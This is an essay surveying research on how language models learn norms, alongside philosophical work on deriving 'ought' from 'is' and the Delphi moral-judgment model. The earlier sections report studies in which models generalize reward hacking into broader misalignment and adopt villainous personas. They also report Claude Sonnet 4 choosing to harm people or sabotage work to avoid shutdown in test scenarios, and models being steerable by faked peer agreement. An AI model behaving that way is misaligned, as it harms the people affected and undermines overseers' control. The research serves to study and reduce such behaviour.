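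Inoculating instructions give incomplete protection. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. Adding an instruction during training to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have done stopped this completely in ordinary use, and reduced misaligned answers from 11 to 2 percent. But when the models received that instruction again after training, they identified as Hitler 90 percent of the time. Some other prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers to 13 percent.

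### Is an instruction like "Oops!"?

Inoculation leaves the conduct in the examples unchanged but adds a reason not to generalize from it. "Oops!" did much the same in the junk experiment, where it made children less likely to protest. It marked the adult's movement as an accident, which can be explained without a rule. Similarly, an instruction to write bad code explains the code without implying that the assistant is generally malicious. Tan and colleagues write that inoculation may work by "explaining away" the malicious intent that a model would otherwise find in the examples.

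The comparison would be closer if models treated the instruction as marking an exception to a rule, but several results suggest that they don't. An instruction can limit how far the conduct spreads whether it condemns the conduct or permits it. The instruction used by Tan and colleagues calls the assistant evil. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which one line presented reward hacking as acceptable. Broader misalignment then fell by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still engaged in reward hacking more than 99 percent of the time. Both instructions make the conduct expected, even though only the second presents it as acceptable.

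An instruction can limit what a model learns from examples without describing or judging the conduct in them. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to write Spanish after the sentence "You are Bob." They then trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters that began with the same sentence. This prefix limited how much the model learned to speak Spanish in general about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Bob" contains no permission to speak Spanish, so the association with Spanish must have been enough by itself. A similar association between the name Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

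Models can also miss the meaning of the instruction. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers used an invented term to mark the setting in which bad conduct belonged. Prompts containing the term later brought out bad conduct, often even when they said the model was *not* in that setting. A model that understood the exception should have behaved normally in those cases.

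General statements about what is acceptable may not help at all. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that first learned from about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good conduct, then practiced reward hacking on programming problems with faulty tests. The documents did not prevent broader misalignment. If the misalignment spread because the model believed that reward hacking breaks a rule, the documents should have reduced it, provided the model had absorbed them. The paper's title suggests that it had not absorbed them deeply.

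Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence that a change of persona, the character a model takes on, is involved. They looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that became stronger after training on bad advice. One of these, which they called a "toxic persona", was also active when the model read text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less common. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad answers also referred to themselves as something other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy".

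*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four other models. A search of a million web documents for text connected with these patterns found many stories about villains and domination. This suggests that models learn such characters from ordinary writing, and that a narrow set of bad examples makes one of these characters more prominent.

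These two explanations are compatible, because a persona may be a bundle of statistical associations. A model may associate insecure code with crime and contempt for people because they appear together in stories about villains. Such associations would also help explain why the narrow training makes some answers more misaligned than others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal response to a question before the training can help predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards.

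Models may sometimes infer rules from examples, but these findings make it unnecessary to assume that a model trained on bad code has learned that bad conduct is required or right. Researchers could test for an inferred rule by comparing two instructions that make the conduct equally probable, one that allows it and one that forbids it but adds that it will happen anyway. If the two instructions led to different behavior later, the model would be using information about what is permitted.

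### Agreeing with the other agents

Models that work in groups can also take other agents as a guide, which is often sensible because another agent may know the answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito et al., 2026) points out that most earlier studies used questions with correct answers. In such studies, a model that changes its answer to match the group may only be trying to get it right, which psychologists call informational conformity. Normative conformity is going along with others to gain acceptance or avoid disapproval.

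*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment that separates informational from normative conformity. Six models voted in simulated meetings on a question with no correct answer, after hearing other participants argue for the opposite choice. Models conformed more when the others supposedly had extra information, which is informational conformity. Five of the six also showed normative conformity. They went along with the group more when the vote was public, when it would count in a performance review, or when they would have to keep working with the same colleagues, though none of these conditions made the group's choice any better.

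But the performance review was fictional, and the other participants could not really reward or punish the model. The model may have predicted how an employee would vote in that situation, just as an assistant model predicts what an assistant would write. *In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that the agents did not maintain a norm of conformity among themselves, because none could affect what another stood to gain or lose. It suggests testing groups in which disagreement has real consequences. The groups in *Reading the Room* came closer to this, because they withheld useful reasoning from newcomers that broke their hidden rule.

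Who states a norm matters less than we might expect. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested agents with norms backed by different degrees of authority, from an order by executives to a casual remark by a few people. Averaged across eight models, conformity was between 80 and 88 percent at every level and did not tend to rise with authority. More capable models were no less likely to conform.

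A casual remark is weaker evidence of a rule than an order, so a learner that weighed the evidence should be less sure the rule exists. Complying could still make sense if it were easy, as it was for the new employee who waited until noon after seeing one colleague do so. The conformity figures don't show whether the models were too sure of the rule or complied because it was easy. The norms were also stated explicitly, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents infer a rule from behavior alone.

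Models may also give more weight to some peers than to others. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that how much a model conforms depends on who the other agents are, and warns that somebody could steer a model by faking agreement among its peers.

### Showing the model why

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that teaching a model the reasons for the right conduct works better than giving it many examples of that conduct in the situations that matter.

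The researchers used three fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could pursue its goal, or avoid being shut down, by seriously harming someone or sabotaging their work. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22 percent of the time on average. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of conversations. The amounts are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
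|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to do harm in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusing in similar scenarios, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same refusals with reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last result is the most surprising, because in those conversations the user had the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on this advice worked as well as training on scenarios close to the test, with less than a twentieth of the text, and the resulting model also did best overall on a broader audit of misconduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios similar to the test, almost never chose the harmful option in one of them. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than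 the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their comparison supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The model had written the plain refusals itself under ordinary instructions, so they were close to what it would have written anyway. If Tan and colleagues are right about surprise, training on such predictable text should change a model little. The answers with better reasoning were less predictable, because the researchers produced them by adding instructions about ethics and then removed those instructions before training.

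Another finding suggests that surprise plays some part. When an instruction to be ruthless came before examples of very good conduct, training reduced misconduct further. This is inoculation in reverse, because the instruction makes good conduct less expected and the model therefore learns more from seeing it.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on fiction about admirable AI characters and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on a large set of this material reduced the rate of harmful choices in one scenario from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about such situations. In similar experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

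Kutasov and colleagues think a model relies on what it has read about AI when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that part of its good conduct was tied to the character it had learned to play. Like the documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the stories described what AI characters did, but they also gave the characters' reasons. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether including the reasons was essential or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

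This kind of training has not solved reward hacking. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested a related method on an open model, gpt-oss-20b. Researchers first trained the model to have a good character, then rewarded it on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The character training did not prevent it from cheating on new tasks.

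Lindsey (2026), writing at Anthropic seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is similarly cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

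## Can observed behavior ever settle what ought to be done?

Developers who train a model on examples of good conduct first have to decide which conduct is good. If Hume was right that no "ought" follows from an "is", they can't decide this just by watching what people do or asking what they approve of. The best-known attempt to prove him wrong, John Searle's "How to Derive 'Ought' from 'Is'", tries to show that a man ought to pay somebody five dollars from the fact that he promised to.

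### Jones's five dollars

*How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (Searle, 1964) begins with a fact about what Jones said and ends with a conclusion about what he ought to do. Each statement in the table follows from the one above it, together with the added premises.

| Statement | Added premises |
|---|---|
| Jones said, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." | – |
| Jones promised to pay Smith. | In certain conditions, saying these words is promising. Those conditions held. |
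| Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay. | To promise is to place oneself under an obligation. |
| Jones is under an obligation to pay. | People who place themselves under an obligation are under it, other things being equal. Other things are equal. |
| Jones ought to pay. | People ought to do what they are under an obligation to do, other things being equal. Other things are equal. |

Searle argues that none of the added premises has to be a moral judgment. Some are facts about English or the circumstances, such as that Jones was speaking seriously and not acting in a play. Others, in his view, are true by definition, because anyone who understands what a promise is knows that it creates an obligation.

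The phrase "other things being equal" allows for cases in which, for example, Jones has promised to do something wrong. Searle accepts that weighing such a reason against the promise often takes a moral judgment. But if nobody can give a reason against paying, he thinks there is nothing to weigh. A critic could reply that "there is no good reason against paying" is itself a judgment about what Jones should do. As a fallback, Searle moves the phrase into the conclusion, which becomes "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" and is still an "ought" statement.

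Searle's derivation relies on the meaning of "promise" as well as on logic, so it is compatible with the narrow version of Hume's law. The dispute is about whether a definition and a fact about speech can together establish a real duty.

The standard objection is that the argument shows only what the institution of promising requires. Dueling was also an institution. Suppose that, under its code, a man who said "I accept your challenge" placed himself under an obligation to fight. By the same steps, he ought to fight, other things being equal. Searle could answer that the wrongness of killing overrides this obligation. But a critic of dueling may deny that there was any real obligation to override, and say only that the code required the man to fight.

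Searle distinguishes questions asked within an institution from questions about it. Within the institution of promising, asking whether people ought to keep their promises is like asking whether triangles have three sides. Whether people ought to have the institution is a separate question. He also imagines an anthropologist who reports that Jones did "what they call promising" and that "according to them" he ought to pay. Searle grants that someone can restate his argument as such a report, but replies that this doesn't make the original invalid.

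That may be right, but the anthropologist's version includes every fact about what Jones said and what his neighbors expect of him. Someone could know all these facts and still ask whether to accept the institution. Observation can therefore establish that a norm of promise-keeping is in force and that it requires Jones to pay. To conclude that he really ought to pay, a person also needs a reason to respect the norm, such as that Smith is relying on the money. Such reasons are much easier to find for promising than for dueling.

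Even if Searle is right, his argument offers little help with a custom like the noon lunch. Jones bound himself by making a promise, but neither the colleagues who eat at noon nor the newcomer who watches them has promised anything.

### The same conduct with opposite goals

Behavior alone does not even show what people want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals by watching them act. The paper models a person as a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function gives each possible action a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns these wants into actions, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The program can observe only the actions.

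For example, two descriptions fit an employee who always goes to lunch at noon:

- She wants to eat at noon, and she always does what she wants most.
- She wants to avoid eating at noon, and she always does what she wants least.

Both descriptions predict every lunch she will ever take. If *p* is her planner and *R* her reward function, her conduct is *p*(*R*). Armstrong and Mindermann define a reversed planner, −*p*, which treats every reward as its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Giving the reversed planner the reversed rewards cancels the two minus signs:

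(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

More observations can't show whether a person is acting to get what she wants, or does everything backwards and wants the opposite of what her actions suggest. Both descriptions give everything she does the same probability, so Bayesian updating never changes the odds between them. What she says doesn't help either, because a person who does everything backwards would also say the opposite of what she meant.

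Any goals fit any behavior if the planner is strange enough. The employee's planner might make her go to lunch at noon regardless of what she wants. This is a serious problem for a machine meant to help her. Without some assumption about her planner, the machine can't rule out goals under which its conduct would fall short of the best result by at least half as much as the worst possible conduct would.

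When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The reversed description of the employee takes only a few more symbols than the sensible one, and in some programming languages it might take fewer. Other absurd descriptions are also very short, such as that she wants nothing and simply acts as she does, or that she always wants to do exactly what she does and so never makes a mistake.

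A realistic description has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most people would call that influence a bias, but would call paying more for better chocolate a preference. A record of purchases doesn't show which is which. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that people's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behavior does, so the rest has to come from assumptions.

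Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the reversed description is about as simple as the sensible one in any reasonable programming language. They only conjecture, with informal arguments, that a realistic description is more complex than the absurd ones. This conjecture could be false if the shortest program that produces human behavior combines people's real goals with their real biases. Even then, reversing both parts of that program would take only a few more symbols.

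They call their result an instance of Hume's problem, treating the person's goals as the "ought". But the employee's goals are also facts about her. A program could identify them perfectly without establishing whether she ought to achieve them. The result therefore shows that behavior leaves people's values uncertain, and whether those values are good is a further question.

### Assuming a little rationality

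The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered this argument on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* with the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. It is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing the best moves he could find, then celebrated by mistake when he won. Russell thinks this interpretation makes the word "preference" meaningless.

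He proposes an assumption of "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the right choice when it is obvious. If someone takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, an observer can conclude that the person prefers the money. The observer can then work from easy choices like this toward harder ones. The assumption allows for people to fail at difficult tasks. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo because he couldn't calculate the winning moves, which were far from obvious. An observer who assumed perfect rationality would have had to conclude that he wanted to lose.

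Stuart Russell added that he and Armstrong don't radically disagree, and this seems right. Assuming minimal rationality is enough to rule out the idea that Kasparov wants to lose, and it is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must bring, because no observation can establish it. They also point out that people often agree about one another's preferences, so people must already share assumptions of this kind.

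Observed behavior is less helpful when a choice is difficult. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline after losing a lot of sleep. A program that assumed the student cared too much about immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A better explanation is that people underestimate how long their work will take.

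Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn such biases from data instead of guessing them. They used simulated agents that moved around a grid looking for rewards. In one version, they started from the assumption that the agents were close to rational. In another, they first trained the program on agents whose goals were given. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network that learned them planned inaccurately, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit.

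A rough idea of someone's biases may be enough. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming people make only random mistakes made a program's inferences much worse. But when the program knew the type of bias, such as shortsightedness, it often did much better, even if it was wrong about the details. Real people are harder because nobody has a complete list of their biases.

### Delphi's verdicts

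A program doesn't have to guess what people approve of from their conduct if people tell it. In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained to give moral judgments. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations from crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for pay. Delphi judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save a child is okay, and that killing one to please a child is wrong. The paper reports that Delphi gave the correct judgment 92.8 percent of the time on situations it had not seen in training.

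The public could also try Delphi online, and according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. It also labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay, but spending $15 billion wasteful. The institute added a disclaimer within days and soon afterwards required users to accept terms and conditions before asking a question.

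In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of "descriptive ethics", meaning that it described people's moral opinions without prescribing what was right. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) replied that a machine that issues moral judgments cannot merely describe people's opinions. A judgment that an action is wrong is a claim about what people ought to do. A survey can show that people disagree about an action, but Delphi had to give one answer, and so in effect treated the prevailing opinion as correct.

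Talat and colleagues explain why this is a mistake by recalling a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, which anyone could check on a scale. Moral questions have no comparable check, so Talat and colleagues call it a category error to average moral opinions as if they were guesses about an ox. They point out that most people in some parts of Europe may hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on those people's judgments could reproduce the prejudice. They add that people have changed their minds about practices such as slavery through dissent and debate, and nobody can debate with Delphi.

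The claim that such a machine can't merely describe is too strong. "Most American raters would call this rude" is a description even if a machine produces it, and the models that estimated Americans' ratings of kissing at the movies did not endorse those ratings. How the average American rates an action can also be checked, like the weight of the ox. The error is to treat that average as the answer to whether the action is wrong. Delphi encouraged this error by answering "It's wrong" without mentioning whose opinion it was predicting.

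When Jiang and colleagues revised the paper, the philosopher Regina Rini joined as an author, and the new version put more weight on the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgments. He later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can overrule popular judgments, and popular judgments can sometimes lead people to revise their principles. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a first step that covers only the popular judgments. They add that AI systems already make morally important decisions, such as which job applicants to reject, so building them without any information about morality is not neutral.

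This is a reasonable defense of collecting moral opinions, but anyone who makes it grants much of the objection. If principles of justice have to correct the majority's judgments, Delphi's answers can inform ethical reasoning but can't be its conclusions.

### What changed in 2025

The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), makes narrower claims. Jiang and colleagues now describe Delphi as predicting "the moral judgements of US participants", most of them educated and white. They report 92.8 percent as the rate at which Delphi's answers match crowdworkers' labels, whereas the earlier paper called those answers correct. They also write that they don't necessarily endorse the judgments in the training data. But they keep some of the older language, including the claim that AI systems need "moral textbooks".

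One of their tests shows how much a model's answers can depend on whether a statement is about what is or what ought to be. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make statements such as "Poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement by the model as bias. They then changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right. They also tested Delphi+, a version with extra training on questions that Delphi had answered badly. The table shows how often each model disagreed.

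| Model | "have the right" | "should have the right" |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Delphi+ | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Jiang and colleagues take the lower rates in the last column as a sign that Delphi has learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. The rates may also be lower because some of the disagreements in the first column were about how people are treated rather than what they deserve. "Homeless people have the right to own property" can be read as a claim about how the world treats homeless people, and someone who denied it might be describing an injustice. The remaining disagreements in the last column are better evidence of bias.

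The journal version also describes a hybrid system that combines Delphi's predictions with written principles, such as a rule against killing, and looks for the judgment that best fits all of them. The hybrid corrects some of Delphi's mistakes on unusual questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. The researchers took the principles from a theory of common morality that they selected, so the hybrid's judgments don't depend only on what crowdworkers think.

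The new wording answers part of the objection by Talat and colleagues, since a prediction about American participants is a description that others can check. But Jiang and colleagues also recommend uses in which the prediction determines what happens, such as choosing the most morally positive sentence for a story. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games. Anyone who uses Delphi in these ways adopts the crowdworkers' opinions as a standard, even if Delphi itself only describes them.

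### Is imitation a fallacy?

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) make a broader objection to any attempt to give machines good values by having them imitate people. They argue that such attempts commit the "naturalistic fallacy", by which they mean deriving an "ought" from an "is". The fact that people behave in racist ways, for instance, does not imply that they ought to. They illustrate this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from people on Twitter. Microsoft shut Tay down after some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages and it responded in kind.

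A developer could try to fill the gap with the premise that machines ought to have human values no matter what. Kim and colleagues accept that this would make the argument valid but ask what justifies the premise. Training only on the behavior of unbiased people wouldn't solve the problem, because people often act against their own moral beliefs without noticing, and studies have found biases even in the judgments of professional ethicists. The developer would also need a standard for deciding who is unbiased.

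Tay is a poor example of the fallacy, because it copied the messages without concluding that they were right. Only a person who judged its output right because people talk that way would have made that mistake. A developer can also have a better reason to use imitation, such as believing that most people in the training data behave decently. Acting on that belief isn't a fallacy, though the belief may be false. The objection therefore refutes one justification for imitation but not others. Kim and colleagues concede that learning from observation doesn't automatically involve the fallacy, particularly if ethical principles validate what the machine learns.

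*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, contrasted "mimetic" with "anchored" alignment. In the 2021 paper, ethical principles provide the anchor. Each principle sets a test that an action must pass, and observation shows whether the action passes.

For example, one principle requires that people's reasons for an action would still hold if everyone with those reasons did the same. Suppose an ambulance driver wants to use the siren on every trip, including routine ones, to arrive sooner. If all ambulance drivers did this, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and sirens would no longer save time. A survey could show whether drivers would ignore them. The result would matter because the principle rules out using the siren on every trip if they would.

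Customs can also affect what ought to be done. In some places, drivers enter a busy road without waiting for a gap, and others expect this and make room. Elsewhere the same move could cause a crash. A self-driving car must take the local custom into account to drive safely. But the reason to follow the custom is the principle of doing the most good for everyone affected, and how common the move is matters only because it affects the outcome.

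Kim and colleagues say they don't try to prove their principles in this paper. A critic could therefore ask what justifies their starting point, the same question they ask about imitation. If part of the answer is that the principles agree with firm moral judgments, such as that theft is usually wrong, people's judgments count as evidence after all.

### Norms as evidence that can be outweighed

The best defense of learning from observed norms treats them as defeasible evidence, meaning that other information can outweigh it. The defense needs a normative premise, though one much weaker than "machines ought to have human values no matter what". The premise could be that if a practice has survived open criticism, including from the people it burdens, this is some reason to think it acceptable. This premise is justified because those people usually know how the practice burdens them and have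 a motive to say so.

The premise also shows when the evidence is poor. Majority approval is weak evidence if the people a practice harms can't safely object, as with slavery. It is also weak evidence if people only appear to approve, as with the students who misjudged one another's views on drinking.

Agreement among many people can't replace such a premise. Suppose 101 people independently judge whether a practice is wrong, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If a prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 percent, the majority will be wrong about 98 percent of the time. In both cases, an observer would typically see a split of about 60 to 40. Galton could check the crowd's accuracy by weighing the ox. With a moral question, an observer has to judge the crowd's reliability in other ways, such as by asking whether its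 members stand to gain from the practice or have heard from the people it harms.

A machine that used norms as defeasible evidence would therefore need a record of who objected to a practice and why, as well as the most common verdict. Three crowdworkers assessed each of Delphi's free-form answers, and the researchers used the majority judgment. If one of the three had objected because the practice harmed people like them, the label would not have shown it.
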